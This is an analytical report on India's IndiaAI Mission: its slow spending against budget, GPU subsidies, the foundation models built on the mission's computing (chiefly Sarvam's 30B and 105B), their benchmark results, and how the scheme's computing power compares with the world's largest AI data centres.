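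## How much of the ₹10,372 crore has been spent?

By 9 February 2026, almost two years into the five-year mission, IndiaAI had received ₹400.94 crore, or 3.9 per cent of the outlay. That money was for all seven pillars, not just computing. The government does not seem to have published a later total.

### Three years of budgets

MeitY has to ask the finance ministry for part of the outlay each financial year (April to March). The budget estimate is the amount set for the year, and the revised estimate is that amount as updated by the government during the year. The figures below, in crores of rupees, come from *Demands for Grants (2026-27)* (2026), the 24th report of the parliamentary Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology, which examines MeitY's budget.

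| Financial year | MeitY asked for | Budget estimate | Revised estimate | Spent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024–25 | 551.75 | 551.75 | 173.00 | 19.24 |
| 2025–26 | 2,000.00 | 2,000.00 | 800.00 | 256.86 by 31 December 2025 |
| 2026–27 | 2,000.00 | 1,000.00 | not yet published | not yet published |

In February 2025 the government cut the mission's first-year budget to ₹173 crore and set aside ₹2,000 crore for the second year, according to Outlook Business' *IndiaAI Mission Sees Rs 2,000 Crore Allocation in Union Budget*. It evidently expected a fast start, since the first GPU bids had just come in and IndiaAI had just invited proposals for foundation models. But the mission spent only ₹19 crore in its first year, about 1% of its second-year budget.

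Menon calculates that the mission has used less than half of its budget since its launch. This estimate is on the high side because it counts the whole ₹800 crore revised estimate for 2025–26 as spent, when the mission had used 32 per cent of it by the end of December. MeitY as a whole had used 64 per cent of its revised budget by then.

Spending sped up early in 2026. IndiaAI had received ₹379 crore for the year by 9 February, ₹122 crore more than the mission had spent by the end of December. The two figures may not measure quite the same thing, but they suggest that spending rose from less than ₹1 crore a day to about ₹3 crore. To use the full ₹800 crore by 31 March, the mission would have needed to spend more than ₹8 crore a day from then on. Indian ministries often spend heavily in March, but a shortfall seems likely. The final figure should appear in the February 2027 budget.

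Little is known about spending in 2026–27. Citing a ministry reply to the Rajya Sabha, *India's AI Ecosystem* (Roy and Kushe, 2026) reports that the government had released nothing for that year. Its figures match a reply from February 2026, before the financial year had begun, so the zero probably doesn't reflect the pace of spending. Business Standard's *Skill development, corporate affairs ministries top H1 FY27 underspenders* (2026) reports that only 19 of 47 major ministries used more than 45 per cent of their allocations between April and September 2026. Slow spending is therefore common among major ministries, but those figures cover whole ministries and don't show how quickly the mission spent its money.

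### The standing committee's criticism

The committee questioned MeitY officials on 24 February 2026 and presented its report on 16 March. It asked why spending was low on the mission and on two larger programmes that subsidise chip and electronics factories. It also called MeitY's failure to persuade the finance ministry to grant the money it wanted "a matter of concern". ThePrint's *MeitY failed to convince finance ministry for funds for key tech initiatives* (2026) says the panel wanted more realistic budgets, but the report's recommendations emphasise larger budgets more.

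According to the published minutes, members asked why procurement of the promised 10,000 GPUs was late. The minutes record no answer. Cloud companies had already onboarded about 38,000 GPUs, so the members may have expected the government to buy its own.

MeitY explained in writing that the mission's early work had gone into setting up institutions, drafting frameworks, consulting interested groups and finalising guidelines. This is a good explanation for 2024–25, because the compute portal opened less than a month before the financial year ended, but a weaker one for 2025–26, when the portal was open all year. MeitY added that work had accelerated in recent months, naming capacity building, research, "ecosystem enablement" and international collaboration but not computing, the largest pillar.

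The ministry also said the India AI Impact Summit, held in Delhi in February 2026, had affected its spending plans. The government spent ₹65 crore on the event, according to The Tribune's *Rs 65 crore spent on India AI Impact Summit*. That is more than three times what the whole mission spent in its first year, though MeitY did not say how much of the ₹65 crore came from the mission's budget.

The committee worried about hardware costs, supply delays, and the power and water that data centres use. These are problems for the cloud companies, which buy and run the machines, so they do not directly explain why the government has spent so little.

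Low spending in one year also makes it harder to get money for the next. MeitY told the committee that the finance ministry bases budgets partly on past spending. Unspent grants go back to the treasury each March, so the mission cannot carry them over. MeitY said it would ask for more money during 2026–27, but the mission was not among the five schemes it named as priorities for that year. The committee urged MeitY to seek more money for those five schemes.

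### Where does the ₹401 crore figure come from?

veda.ng traces the ₹400.94 crore to an annex to MeitY's reply to Rajya Sabha unstarred question 1668, on 13 February 2026. Ministers answer unstarred questions in writing. IndiaAI had received ₹21.79 crore in 2024–25 and ₹379.15 crore in 2025–26 up to 9 February. Tarry Singh, in *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling*, credits these figures to a February budget note by the Takshashila Institution, but the note gives only the budget figures and came out before the ministry's reply.

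The first-year receipts are ₹2.55 crore higher than the ₹19.24 crore that the budget papers show as spent. IndiaAI probably returned the difference at the end of the year, as the rules on unspent grants require.

Some of the money IndiaAI has received may not have reached cloud companies yet. In early February 2026, agencies carrying out MeitY's schemes held ₹2,987 crore of unspent grants from that financial year, according to the Standing Committee on Communications and Information Technology. That could have included some of the mission's ₹401 crore. As veda.ng points out, the reply gives each pillar's outlay but not its spending, so the public cannot tell how much of the money went to GPUs.

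### A subsidy granted is not a subsidy paid

In May 2026 IndiaAI's public register showed ₹1,325.87 crore in subsidies allocated for computing, more than three times the cash IndiaAI had received for the entire mission by February. Even if the ministry had released the full ₹800 crore by the end of March, IndiaAI would have received only about ₹820 crore since the mission began, so a large part of the ₹1,326 crore was almost certainly still unpaid.

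An allocation is the most the government will pay if the user runs the GPUs. The register has no column for payments. If IndiaAI approves the full subsidy for the start-up that wants eight H100s for 30 days, the register shows ₹3.53 lakh before the team has run anything. If the team rents on demand and finishes in 15 days, the government owes half of that. If the team never starts, the approval lapses and the government owes nothing.

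News reports often miss the difference between money committed and money spent. In mid-2025 Outlook Business wrote that the mission had "disbursed" about ₹111.85 crore in GPU subsidies. Sarvam's ₹98.68 crore made up 88 per cent of that sum, but Yotta was still testing many of Sarvam's GPUs that June.

The largest award for a foundation model is ₹1,058.52 crore, for BharatGen, a consortium led by the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay. That is over two and a half times all the cash IndiaAI had received by February 2026. *IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* explains that MeitY has agreed to release the money as BharatGen reaches milestones, so the award is a poor measure of how much the consortium has been able to spend.

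### Why the GPU count can rise without public spending

Adding a GPU to the portal costs the government almost nothing. By March 2025 companies had agreed to supply 14,517 GPUs, and the mission had spent ₹19 crore across all its pillars. That is about ₹13,000 per GPU, which would cover the rent of one H100 for less than four days. By the end of May the total had passed 34,000 GPUs, but the government would owe nothing for the additional ones until approved users ran them.

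The subsidy bill depends on how much the GPUs are used. A full subsidy on an H100 is ₹61.20 an hour at the on-demand price. For simplicity, the table applies that rate to every GPU, although the chips differ in price.

| GPUs running all year | Government's yearly bill | How long the compute pillar's ₹4,563 crore would last |
|---|---|---|
| 7,418 (the number in use in early 2026) | ₹398 crore | about 11 years |
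| 38,231 (all those onboarded by March 2026) | ₹2,050 crore | just over 2 years |

At the early 2026 level of use, ordinary subsidies would not use up the mission's computing budget in five years. If every onboarded GPU were in use, the subsidies would cost about as much as MeitY requested for the whole mission in 2026–27.

The actual cost could be higher, because the government reportedly also covers the other 60 per cent for teams building foundation models, in return for equity. If it paid the full price for all 7,418 GPUs, the yearly cost would be about ₹994 crore. IndiaAI received well under half of that for all its pillars in the first ten months of 2025–26. This is probably because far fewer GPUs were running for most of the year, as Sarvam's machines came into service in stages, and because payments lag well behind use.

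### Failure, or private capital at work?

Roy and Kushe treat the low spending as evidence that India is not doing enough to meet its ambitions in AI. They argue that the mission spreads limited money and attention over too many areas, and that private investment does not make up for the low public spending. Indian AI start-ups raised $1.34 billion in 2025, only 0.6 per cent of the world total.

That figure measures investment in start-ups, but the compute pillar relies on cloud companies' spending on machines. At about $30,000 per H100, Yotta's 8,192 H100s alone would have cost some $246 million, or a little over ₹2,000 crore at the 2024 exchange rate, which is about five times what IndiaAI had received in total. Low public spending on computing is therefore partly by design.

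But the scheme did not prompt all of that investment, because several bidders owned their GPUs before the portal opened and others resell capacity from Amazon and Google. Private investors also need a return, and Outlook Business notes that cloud companies plan for full use to recover their investment within three years. At ₹153 an hour, an H100 in constant use earns about ₹40 lakh in three years. At 22 per cent use it earns less than ₹9 lakh, while the chip alone costs about ₹25 lakh. A company with plenty of other customers can make up the difference, but one that depends on the mission cannot do so for long.

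The private-capital argument also does not apply to most of the mission's other work, where slow spending mostly means that the work has yet to happen. The six pillars besides computing, and overheads, have a combined budget of ₹5,809 crore. Even if IndiaAI had spent all its cash on them, it would have used less than 7 per cent of that. The mission has met its targets for the number of students supported, but only 27 of 570 planned AI labs were open in early 2026. It aims to finance 1,050 start-ups from a ₹1,942.5 crore pillar, but the example the government highlights, according to veda.ng, is a programme that supported ten start-ups in Europe.

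Tarry Singh argues that spending has been slow because, when the Cabinet approved the mission, officials had no ready-made way to pay model builders through equity stakes, milestone grants or cloud credits. Singh says they had to design arrangements that would satisfy public auditors. India's main semiconductor programme had a similar problem, spending only 9 per cent of its 2024–25 budget, partly because companies had to sign complex agreements before they could receive money. In the next nine months it spent ₹2,886 crore, more than four times the previous year's total. The IndiaAI Mission's spending could jump in the same way, but its compute pillar would still need more users.

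The mission is far behind on its spending. If it used the full ₹800 crore in 2025–26 and uses the full ₹1,000 crore in 2026–27, it will have spent about ₹1,820 crore after three of its five years. To spend the rest on time, it would need nearly ₹4,300 crore a year, more than four times its current budget. Only the ₹883 crore FutureSkills pillar has longer, with eight years of funding. Singh expects the government to trim the outlay quietly through smaller annual budgets if spending does not speed up. On these figures, such a cut looks more likely than not.

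*Push for more AI funds* (Das and Aryan, 2025) reported that AI infrastructure providers and technology firms wanted the government to double the outlay, though an official said MeitY had received no such proposal and was not considering one. A larger outlay would have made no difference while the mission was spending so little of the existing one.

If computing keeps getting cheaper, as Sahdev expects, the delay will let each unspent rupee buy more GPU time later. But teams that needed the computing in 2025 will still have lost time.

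Public spending on computing may soon rise. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* reports an order for an AI system capable of 1.1 exaflops (1.1 × 10<sup>18</sup> calculations per second), and the government also plans to buy five years of GPU time in advance. It will have to pay for both whether or not anyone uses them.

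## What AI models has the computing produced?

Sarvam AI, a Bengaluru start-up, has used the mission's computing to build two large language models, and at least three other teams have also used it to build models. Sarvam's models are free to download and handle Indian languages well. But in independent tests in April 2026, they scored below foreign models of similar size that are also free.

### From 506 proposals to 20

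IndiaAI had received 506 proposals for foundation models by 30 April 2025, according to MeitY. It chose Sarvam that month and three more start-ups in May: Soket AI, Gnani AI and Gan AI. Ashwini Vaishnaw, the minister, told the new teams to aim for the world's top five in their fields.

The list had grown to 12 by February 2026. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) names the other eight as Avataar AI, BharatGen, Fractal Analytics, GenLoop, Intellihealth, Shodh AI, Tech Mahindra's Maker's Lab and Zenteiq. PIB describes all 12 as start-ups, but BharatGen is a university-led consortium and Tech Mahindra is one of India's largest IT companies.

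By August 2026 the government had selected 20 of the 506 proposals, about 4 per cent. *Govt Backs 20 Indigenous AI Models, Approves 237 Compute Projects* divides them into 12 large multimodal models, which work with images or sound as well as text, and eight small language models, which are cheaper to run. The applicants keep the intellectual property, so the government cannot make a team publish its model unless the terms of the award require it. A company could therefore use public money to build a product that only its own customers can use.

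The same parliamentary reply lists some of the models teams had launched. The table compares them with what the first teams promised in May 2025.

| Team | Original plan | Launched by August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam AI | Open-source model with 120 billion parameters | Models with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters, and an assistant called Indus |
| Soket AI | Open-source model with 120 billion parameters, for defence, health care and education | None listed |
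| Gnani AI | Voice model with 14 billion parameters | Speech-to-speech model |
| Gan AI | Text-to-speech model with 70 billion parameters | None listed |
| BharatGen | Chosen later | Multilingual foundation models |
| Avataar AI | Chosen later | Video generation model |

The reply mentions four of the first 12 teams as examples, so the others may have launched something too. But if Soket had finished a 120-billion-parameter model, a minister defending the programme would probably have mentioned it.

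### Sarvam's 4,096 GPUs

Sarvam's use of 4,096 H100s for six months reportedly cost ₹246.71 crore, or about ₹138 per GPU-hour over 1.79 crore (17.9 million) GPU-hours. That rate is plausible for a long reservation, since the lowest bid for a one-month reservation was ₹134.10 in May 2025.

It is less clear who paid the ₹148 crore that the 40 per cent subsidy did not cover. The government may have paid it in return for shares, but veda.ng, citing press reports, describes the ₹98.68 crore subsidy itself as "compulsorily convertible debentures", a loan that must later turn into shares. In November 2026 Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar said the mission had given about 20 start-ups a 40 per cent discount and paid the cloud companies, not Sarvam, according to Kanchwala's *India’s Sarvam AI Launches Upgraded 105B Model*. Kumar did not mention any help with the remaining 60 per cent.

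If Sarvam paid that share itself, the government is getting its stake for ₹98.68 crore. At Sarvam's latest valuation, that would buy about 0.7 per cent of the company, below the reported 1 to 2 per cent, though the contract may have set a lower price. The contract is not public, so either reading could be right.

The grant seems to have lasted longer than six months. Yotta was still preparing many of the GPUs in June 2025, and Sarvam's subsidised access ended in March 2026, according to *Sarvam Unveils Upgraded 105B AI Model* (Faisal, 2026). The total number of hours probably did not change.

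Sarvam's departure may have greatly reduced use of the scheme's GPUs. If all of Sarvam's GPUs were among the 7,418 that users were running in early 2026, it accounted for 55 per cent of the use, and other teams would have had to take up more than 4,000 GPUs to keep the total from falling.

### How the two models work

Sarvam presented its models at the India AI Impact Summit in February 2026 and released them on 6 March under the Apache 2.0 licence, according to Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0*. The licence lets anyone use, change and sell the models.

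Both models have a "mixture-of-experts" design. A conventional language model uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word) that it reads or writes. Sarvam divided much of each model into 128 groups of parameters, called experts, and a small router picks a few of them for each token. In the larger model, the router picks eight, and one more expert always runs. This 105B model uses only 10.3 billion parameters for each token, according to its model card, Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-105B*. The 30B model uses 2.4 billion. Each answer therefore takes much less computation, though the machine still needs enough memory for the whole model.

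Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B* describes how the company trained the two models. They first learned to predict text, the 30B model from 16 trillion tokens and the 105B model from 12 trillion. The text included web pages, computer code, mathematics and a large amount of material in the ten most widely spoken Indian languages, and other AI models had written some of it. Sarvam then trained both models on examples of good answers. In the last stage, reinforcement learning, the models attempted problems and received a reward for correct or well-written solutions. Sarvam focused this stage on problems the models solved some of the time, since they learn little from those they always solve or always fail.

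Sarvam says it trained the models from scratch, entirely in India, on the mission's GPUs. But it used Nvidia's software for the main training, according to Nvidia's account of the project, and Google's Gemini 3 to grade the models' Indian-language answers.

The final training runs needed only a small share of the computing that Sarvam received. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six calculations per active parameter for each token. That gives about 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> calculations for the 105B model and 2.3 × 10<sup>23</sup> for the 30B, together about three times as many as for GPT-3. H100s sustaining 0.4 petaflops each would finish both runs in about 675,000 GPU-hours, less than 4 per cent of the grant.

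The true share must be higher. Mixture-of-experts models tend to use GPUs less efficiently, and the estimate excludes experiments, failed runs, synthetic text and reinforcement learning. Sarvam also trained a 3-billion-parameter model and may have used some of the hours for its speech models. But even if these factors multiplied the total by five, more than four-fifths of the hours would remain unaccounted for. Either Sarvam used most of its grant for research and preparation, or it did not use all the hours, in which case the government's final bill should be lower than ₹98.68 crore.

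### Sarvam's tests and independent tests

The model card compares the 105B model with three 2025 models of roughly the same size: GLM-4.5-Air from the Chinese company Z.ai, gpt-oss-120b from OpenAI and Qwen3-Next from Alibaba. Higher scores are better.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GLM-4.5-Air | gpt-oss-120b | Qwen3-Next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU Pro (academic knowledge) | 81.7 | 81.4 | 80.8 | 82.7 |
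| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 78.7 | 75.0 | 80.1 | 77.2 |
| AIME 25 (competition mathematics) | 88.3 | 83.3 | 90.0 | 87.8 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming problems) | 71.7 | 59.5 | 72.3 | 68.7 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing real software) | 45.0 | 57.6 | 50.6 | 60.9 |
| τ² Bench (customer service with software tools) | 68.3 | 53.2 | 65.8 | 55.0 |

On these figures the model is about as good as its competitors at knowledge and mathematics, better at customer-service tasks and worst at fixing software. Sarvam's announcement gives Qwen3-Next 34.46 on SWE-bench, which would put Sarvam's model ahead of it, but the model card gives 60.9, which is probably a correction. The announcement also gives the 30B model two scores on AIME 25, 80.0 in a table and 88.3 in the text. The second is the same as the 105B model's score, so someone may have copied it by mistake.

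Sarvam's models did less well in independent tests. In April, Artificial Analysis, a company that runs the same tests on many models, gave them these scores on its Intelligence Index (*Sarvam 105B and Sarvam 30B*, 2026).

| Around 100 billion parameters | Score | Around 30 billion parameters | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 33 | GLM-4.7-Flash | 30 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 27 | Nemotron Cascade 2 | 28 |
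| GLM-4.5-Air | 23 | Qwen3 30B | 22 |
| INTELLECT-3 | 22 | Qwen3 32B | 17 |
| Sarvam 105B | 18 | Sarvam 30B | 12 |

Both Sarvam models came last in their group, and three of the smaller models beat the 105B. For comparison, the best model of any kind scored 51 on version 4.0 of the index, an average of ten tests, when Artificial Analysis introduced it, according to *Artificial Analysis Revamps Intelligence Index*.

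Sarvam's 105B model beat GLM-4.5-Air on 13 of the 15 tests on the model card but scored five points lower on the index. The choice of tests probably explains most of this difference. Developers have known MMLU and similar exams for years and train their models with them in mind. The index puts more weight on practical work and on whether a model avoids guessing, and Sarvam's models were weak at some of that. The 105B completed 1.5 per cent of hard tasks in a computer terminal, compared with 20.5 per cent for GLM-4.5-Air. Both Sarvam models also tended to guess when they should have declined to answer, which is a serious fault in models meant for public services, where a confident wrong answer about a pension or a medicine can do harm.

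The 105B did better on other tasks that involve planning and using tools, scoring 25, ahead of GLM-4.5-Air at 21 and INTELLECT-3 at 20. This agrees with Sarvam's own customer-service result.

Artificial Analysis says that the competing models of around 100 billion parameters use more of them for each token than Sarvam's does, which would make Sarvam's cheaper to run. But gpt-oss-120b, the best of the group, uses only about 5 billion, half as many as Sarvam's.

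### Are they better in Indian languages?

Sarvam's results are much stronger in Indian languages, which are the main reason for building the models. The company wrote 110 prompts in English, 50 of them ordinary conversation and the rest science, mathematics and coding. It translated each into the 22 languages recognised in the constitution, and wrote every translation in both the language's own script and the Latin letters that many Indians use in text messages, making 4,840 prompts in all. Gemini 3 compared pairs of answers on fluency, correct use of the language and script, usefulness and length. Sarvam's 105B model won 90 per cent of the comparisons on average and the 30B won 89 per cent.

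A win rate shows which answer was better but not whether either was good. The prompts were also first written in English, so they test how well a model writes Tamil or Odia but barely test its knowledge of Indian law or farming. The company that built the models also designed the test. Still, a 90 per cent win rate is too high for small biases in the test to explain, and the judge was a competitor's model.

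Sarvam AI's models probably work less well in Santali or Manipuri than in the ten Indian languages that got most of the multilingual training. Sarvam AI's *Sarvam-30B*, the smaller model's card, describes performance across 22 languages. Its documentation for paying customers, *Sarvam-105B*, lists only those ten and English.

The models also process Indian scripts more efficiently. A model's tokenizer splits text into tokens, and one designed mainly for English may split an Indian word into many small pieces. If one tokenizer uses four tokens for a word and another uses two, the second model can write that word in half the steps. Sarvam designed its tokenizer for all 22 languages and reports the largest gains for Odia, Santali and Manipuri, which other tokenizers handle badly.

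### The November upgrade

Sarvam released a new version of the larger model, Sarvam-105B-1711, on 22 November 2026. *印度 Sarvam AI 發表升級版開源模型 單張顯卡即可運行* (葉, 2026), a report for a Taiwanese news site, gives the company's results. On eight tests of conversational agents, which talk to users and carry out tasks for them, the average rose from 42.6 to 73.9. The Indian-language score rose from 30.1 to 79.1.

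Sarvam had advertised the first version as the best available in Indian languages, yet it scored only 30.1 on the company's later measure. The two tests differ, and a model can beat weak competitors while doing badly at a harder task. Still, the low score suggests that the 90 per cent win rate overstated how good the model was.

According to figures that Kanchwala quotes from a post on X, the new version is level with Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which scored 74.0 on the same eight tests, and ahead of OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, which scored 66.3. These are small, cheap models rather than the most capable ones of late 2026, and Sarvam places its own model in the "Flash-Lite" class.

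It is hard to say how Sarvam's 105B model compares with the leading open models. In November Artificial Analysis' *Sarvam* listed it without a score on the current version of the index, which combines nine tests of skills such as software engineering, physics and office work. The model's April score of 18 comes from an older version, so comparing it with scores from late 2026 would be misleading. In April gpt-oss-120b was 15 points ahead, and no test of both models since then shows whether Sarvam has closed the gap.

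Sarvam's prices are low, at ₹10 per million input tokens and ₹25 per million output tokens. With three times as much input as output, the average is ₹13.75 per million tokens, or about 15 US cents, compared with 85 cents for Flash-Lite. But Sarvam calls these prices introductory and promises them only until the end of 2026.

A compressed version of the model fits on a single workstation GPU with 96 gigabytes of memory, so a bank or government office could run it on its own premises. The mission deserves only part of the credit for the upgrade, because Sarvam's subsidised access had ended eight months earlier.

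### BharatGen's larger award

BharatGen's award is the programme's largest, but sources differ on whether it is ₹988.6 crore or ₹1,058.52 crore. There seems to be no official explanation for the difference. The larger figure may include a later addition or costs other than computing.

*IndiaAI's Absorption Ceiling* describes BharatGen's ₹988.6 crore award as about four times the next highest. If the next highest is Sarvam's, the award is about four times Sarvam's full bill of ₹246.71 crore but more than ten times Sarvam's subsidy, so the government probably counts BharatGen's award at full cost. BharatGen is a consortium of public institutions, so it has no shares to give in return for the part that a subsidy doesn't cover. At Sarvam's hourly rate, the award would pay for 4,096 H100s for two years.

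BharatGen's main release so far is Param2, a multilingual mixture-of-experts model with 17 billion parameters. Tarry Singh counts it among the mission's real achievements because anyone can download and test it. Param2 is a little over half the size of Sarvam's smaller model. Artificial Analysis's April report on Indian models did not include it.

Sarvam has built much larger models than BharatGen for much less money. The comparison isn't fair yet, because the government pays BharatGen as it reaches milestones and most of the award was probably unspent when Param2 came out, but it will become fair as the rest is paid. BharatGen's award is four times Sarvam's bill, so BharatGen ought to produce either a much better model or something that Sarvam has no commercial reason to build, such as good support for languages with few paying customers.

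### Should India build models or adapt them?

A team can also build an AI model for Indian users by training a foreign open model further on Indian data. Sarvam itself did this with its Sarvam-M model of May 2025, which had the architecture of Mistral Small, an open French model (NVIDIA, 2025).

The strongest argument for adapting an existing model is that it produces a good result for less money. Renting eight H100s for 30 days, enough to adapt a model to a particular field, cost ₹8.81 lakh through the portal before any subsidy. Sarvam's bill would have paid for about 2,800 such projects. A team that started with gpt-oss-120b in April 2026 would have had a model that already scored 33 on the index, compared with 18 for Sarvam's, and would have needed to improve only its performance in Indian languages.

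Foreign developers are also improving the Indian-language quality of AI models, at no charge to India. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), Nvidia's paper on its latest open models, reports gains of 21 to 26 percentage points over the previous version on four measures of Indian-language quality, which closely resemble those in Sarvam's test. In a separate experiment, increasing the share of Indian-language text in the training data from 10 to 30 per cent raised average scores on four tests from 63.1 to 65.6. Nvidia plans to release the synthetic text and the software that produced it, which Indian teams could then use.

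Supporters of building AI models in India often say that the country should not depend on foreign companies. At the Bengaluru Tech Summit in November, Sarvam's other co-founder, Vivek Raghavan, said that India was "exporting data and importing intelligence". That is a good argument against sending Indians' data to a service abroad, but a weaker one against using open models, which companies can run in India and developers cannot take back once people have downloaded them.

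If the best American and Chinese companies kept their future models closed, India would need people who know how to train a large model, and few learn that without doing it. This seems the best argument for the programme. Sarvam has designed an architecture, prepared trillions of tokens of data and managed a training run across thousands of GPUs. Its progress between February and November suggests that the team learned from the experience. Kanchwala reports in *Sarvam Bets Big On India's AI Future With Trillion-Parameter Model* that the company has also announced plans for a model with more than a trillion parameters.

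A team that builds a model from scratch can also choose its tokenizer, while a team that adapts an existing model can replace the tokenizer but then has to teach the model the new tokens. Sarvam says its 30B model produces three to six times as much text per H100 as a comparable Qwen3 model, and up to ten times as much in Indian languages. Part of that gain comes from software that Sarvam rewrote to run its own model faster, which someone could also have done for Qwen. But the tokenizer also contributes, and would save a service with millions of users money on every answer.

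Sarvam-M, which Sarvam adapted from an existing model, scored 8 on the index, below both of the models the company built from scratch. But Sarvam-M came out ten months earlier, and its base model was already ageing. A model adapted from gpt-oss-120b would have been much harder to beat.

The main benefit of building models from scratch is the skills, and a country doesn't need to acquire them 20 times over. The case for building therefore supports a few well-funded teams. Most of the others would probably get further by adapting existing models. That approach might suit the eight small language models on the government's list well, as it would specialised work such as Intellihealth's.

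In July Sarvam announced Epoch Builder, a platform where companies can adapt Sarvam's models to their own needs (*Sarvam AI Launches Epoch Builder for India-Centric AI Models*, 2026). In November it opened Token Factory, which gives developers access to eight models running in India. Six of the eight are Chinese, Faisal reports, and critics asked why a company chosen to build Indian models was selling foreign ones. Kumar answered that the service runs on GPUs Sarvam obtained without government help and doesn't conflict with training its own models. His answer is reasonable as far as public money goes, but the service exists because Indian developers want those foreign models.

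### Who uses the models?

Sarvam uses its 30B model to run Samvaad, a service that lets companies build voice and chat agents, and its 105B model to run its Indus assistant. In November it launched Prism, a model for making quick decisions. Free Press Journal's *Sarvam AI Unveils Prism Decision-Making Model With 44ms Response Time* says Sarvam built Prism on the 105B model. 葉 names banks and government departments as the main target customers for the upgraded model. It is unclear how many people use any of these products.

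Sarvam raised $234 million in June 2026, which suggests that investors expect it to find customers. But they invested in the whole company, including its speech products, so the funding shows little about demand for the two models.

Downloads are the best public measure of use outside Sarvam. The model card showed 19,440 downloads of the 105B in one month in spring 2026, but one person or automated system can download a model many times, and many people download models only to try them. None of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face, the website where developers share models, offered the 105B at the time, although 34 users had asked for it. Anyone who wanted to use it had to find the hardware or go through Sarvam.

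There is even less evidence of use in public services, which were a large part of the original plan. When the government selected Sarvam, it said the model would improve access to public services through the projects "2047: Citizen Connect" and "AI4Pragati". The August 2026 reply mentioned 20 AI tools used in public institutions, but those came from hackathons and innovation contests, and neither of Sarvam's projects was among the launches it listed.

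## How large is 38,000 GPUs by world standards, and who controls the supply?

The 38,231 GPUs that cloud companies had added to the scheme by March 2026 have about as much computing power as 45,000 of Nvidia's H100s. A single American data centre, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has about 25 times as much. American companies designed every chip in the scheme, and two of them, Amazon and Google, also seem to run many of the machines.

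### Converting the count into H100s

The research group Epoch AI compares chips by converting them into H100 equivalents. Its *AI Chip Sales* divides the number of 8-bit calculations a chip can do per second by the number an H100 can do, which is 1,979 trillion according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*. Eight-bit numbers are short and imprecise, but chips process them quickly and AI developers now use them widely.

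Nvidia's B200 can perform 4,500 trillion operations per second, according to *GPU Hardware Specifications* (2026), so it counts as 2.3 H100s. The H200 counts as one H100 and the older A100 as about a third of one, based on figures in Spillfill's *AI Accelerator Comparison Tables* (2024). The table applies these ratios to IndiaAI's latest list of chips.

| Chip | Number | H100 equivalents per chip | Total |
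|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 and H200 | 24,412 | 1.0 | 24,400 |
| Nvidia B200 | 8,192 | 2.3 | 18,600 |
| Google Trillium | 5,548 | 0.9 | 5,100 |
| AMD MI300X and MI325X | 1,224 | 1.3 | 1,600 |
| All others | 5,705 | 0.1 to 0.9 | 1,500 |
| Total | 45,081 | | about 51,000 |

Excluding chips that companies have added since March 2026, the total is about 45,000. Yotta supplied 46 per cent of the GPUs in the March count but about 60 per cent of the computing power, because it offers all the B200s.

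These figures are theoretical ratings. Some of the H100s are the slower PCIe version, and the conversion ignores memory and the links between chips, which matter a great deal in practice. It also counts all the chips on offer, not just those in use. If the 7,418 GPUs that users were running in early 2026 were all H100s, they had less than 1 per cent of Colossus 2's computing power.

Electricity use is a second measure of the scheme's size. An H100 is rated at 700 watts and a B200 at 1,000, but the small chips use much less, so the 38,231 GPUs average about 700 watts each, or 27 megawatts in total. Epoch AI estimates that a data centre draws roughly twice the rated power of its chips, because servers, networks and cooling also need electricity. The whole scheme would therefore draw about 54 megawatts with every chip running.

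### The scheme beside the largest data centres

As of November 2026, the largest AI data centre by power was New Carlisle, which Amazon runs for the AI company Anthropic. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) estimates its capacity at about 1,037 megawatts, followed by Colossus 2 at 946. Each has more than 17 times the power of the Indian scheme. Epoch AI warns that its estimates can easily be off by a factor of 1.4, which could change the order of the top two but would still leave both far more powerful than the Indian scheme.

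The gap is larger in computing power, because Colossus 2 has newer chips that do more per watt. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) estimates that the site has 1.11 million H100 equivalents and cost $35.8 billion, about 30 times the IndiaAI Mission's outlay for all seven pillars. Its owner, SpaceXAI, is expected to add 700,000 H100 equivalents by early 2027, about 16 times the Indian scheme's computing power.

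China offers a closer comparison. Epoch AI's *AI chips* illustrates how far China is behind with Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, which has 7 per cent of Colossus 2's capacity. That is about 78,000 H100 equivalents, which is more computing power than all 14 Indian providers offer together.

India's target looked less modest when the mission began. In August 2024, when IndiaAI opened its tender, the largest data centre in the world had 80,000 H100 equivalents. The 45,000 that India eventually gathered would have been more than half of that. Epoch AI finds that the capacity of the largest data centre has doubled every seven months since.

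Chip companies had sold about 20 million H100 equivalents worldwide by the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI. The mission's chips amount to a little over 0.2 per cent of that, though India has more than a sixth of the world's people. That share is shrinking, since Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the world's AI computing capacity has grown 2.6-fold in a year. In the third quarter of 2026 Broadcom, which helps Google produce its TPUs, shipped 2 million H100 equivalents of those chips, or as much computing power as the whole Indian scheme every two days.

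### What could 12,896 H100s train?

The first round of bidding brought offers of 12,896 H100s. Suppose one team could use all of them for 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds. For training, developers mostly use 16-bit numbers, and an H100 can do 989.5 trillion 16-bit calculations a second on paper. A well-run training job achieves about 40 per cent of that. The total is:

12,896 × 9.895 × 10<sup>14</sup> × 0.4 × 7.776 × 10<sup>6</sup> ≈ 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> calculations

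| Training run | Calculations |
|---|---|
| GPT-3 (2020) | 3.1 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| Sarvam 105B (2026) | 7.4 × 10<sup>23</sup> |
| 12,896 H100s for 90 days | 4 × 10<sup>25</sup> |
| Grok 4 (2025) | about 5 × 10<sup>26</sup> |

That would have been enough for a leading model in 2023, since OpenAI's GPT-4 probably took about half as much. It is 54 times what Sarvam needed for the main training of its larger model. But Grok 4, from Elon Musk's company xAI, took about 12 times more, which would take the 12,896 H100s just over three years.

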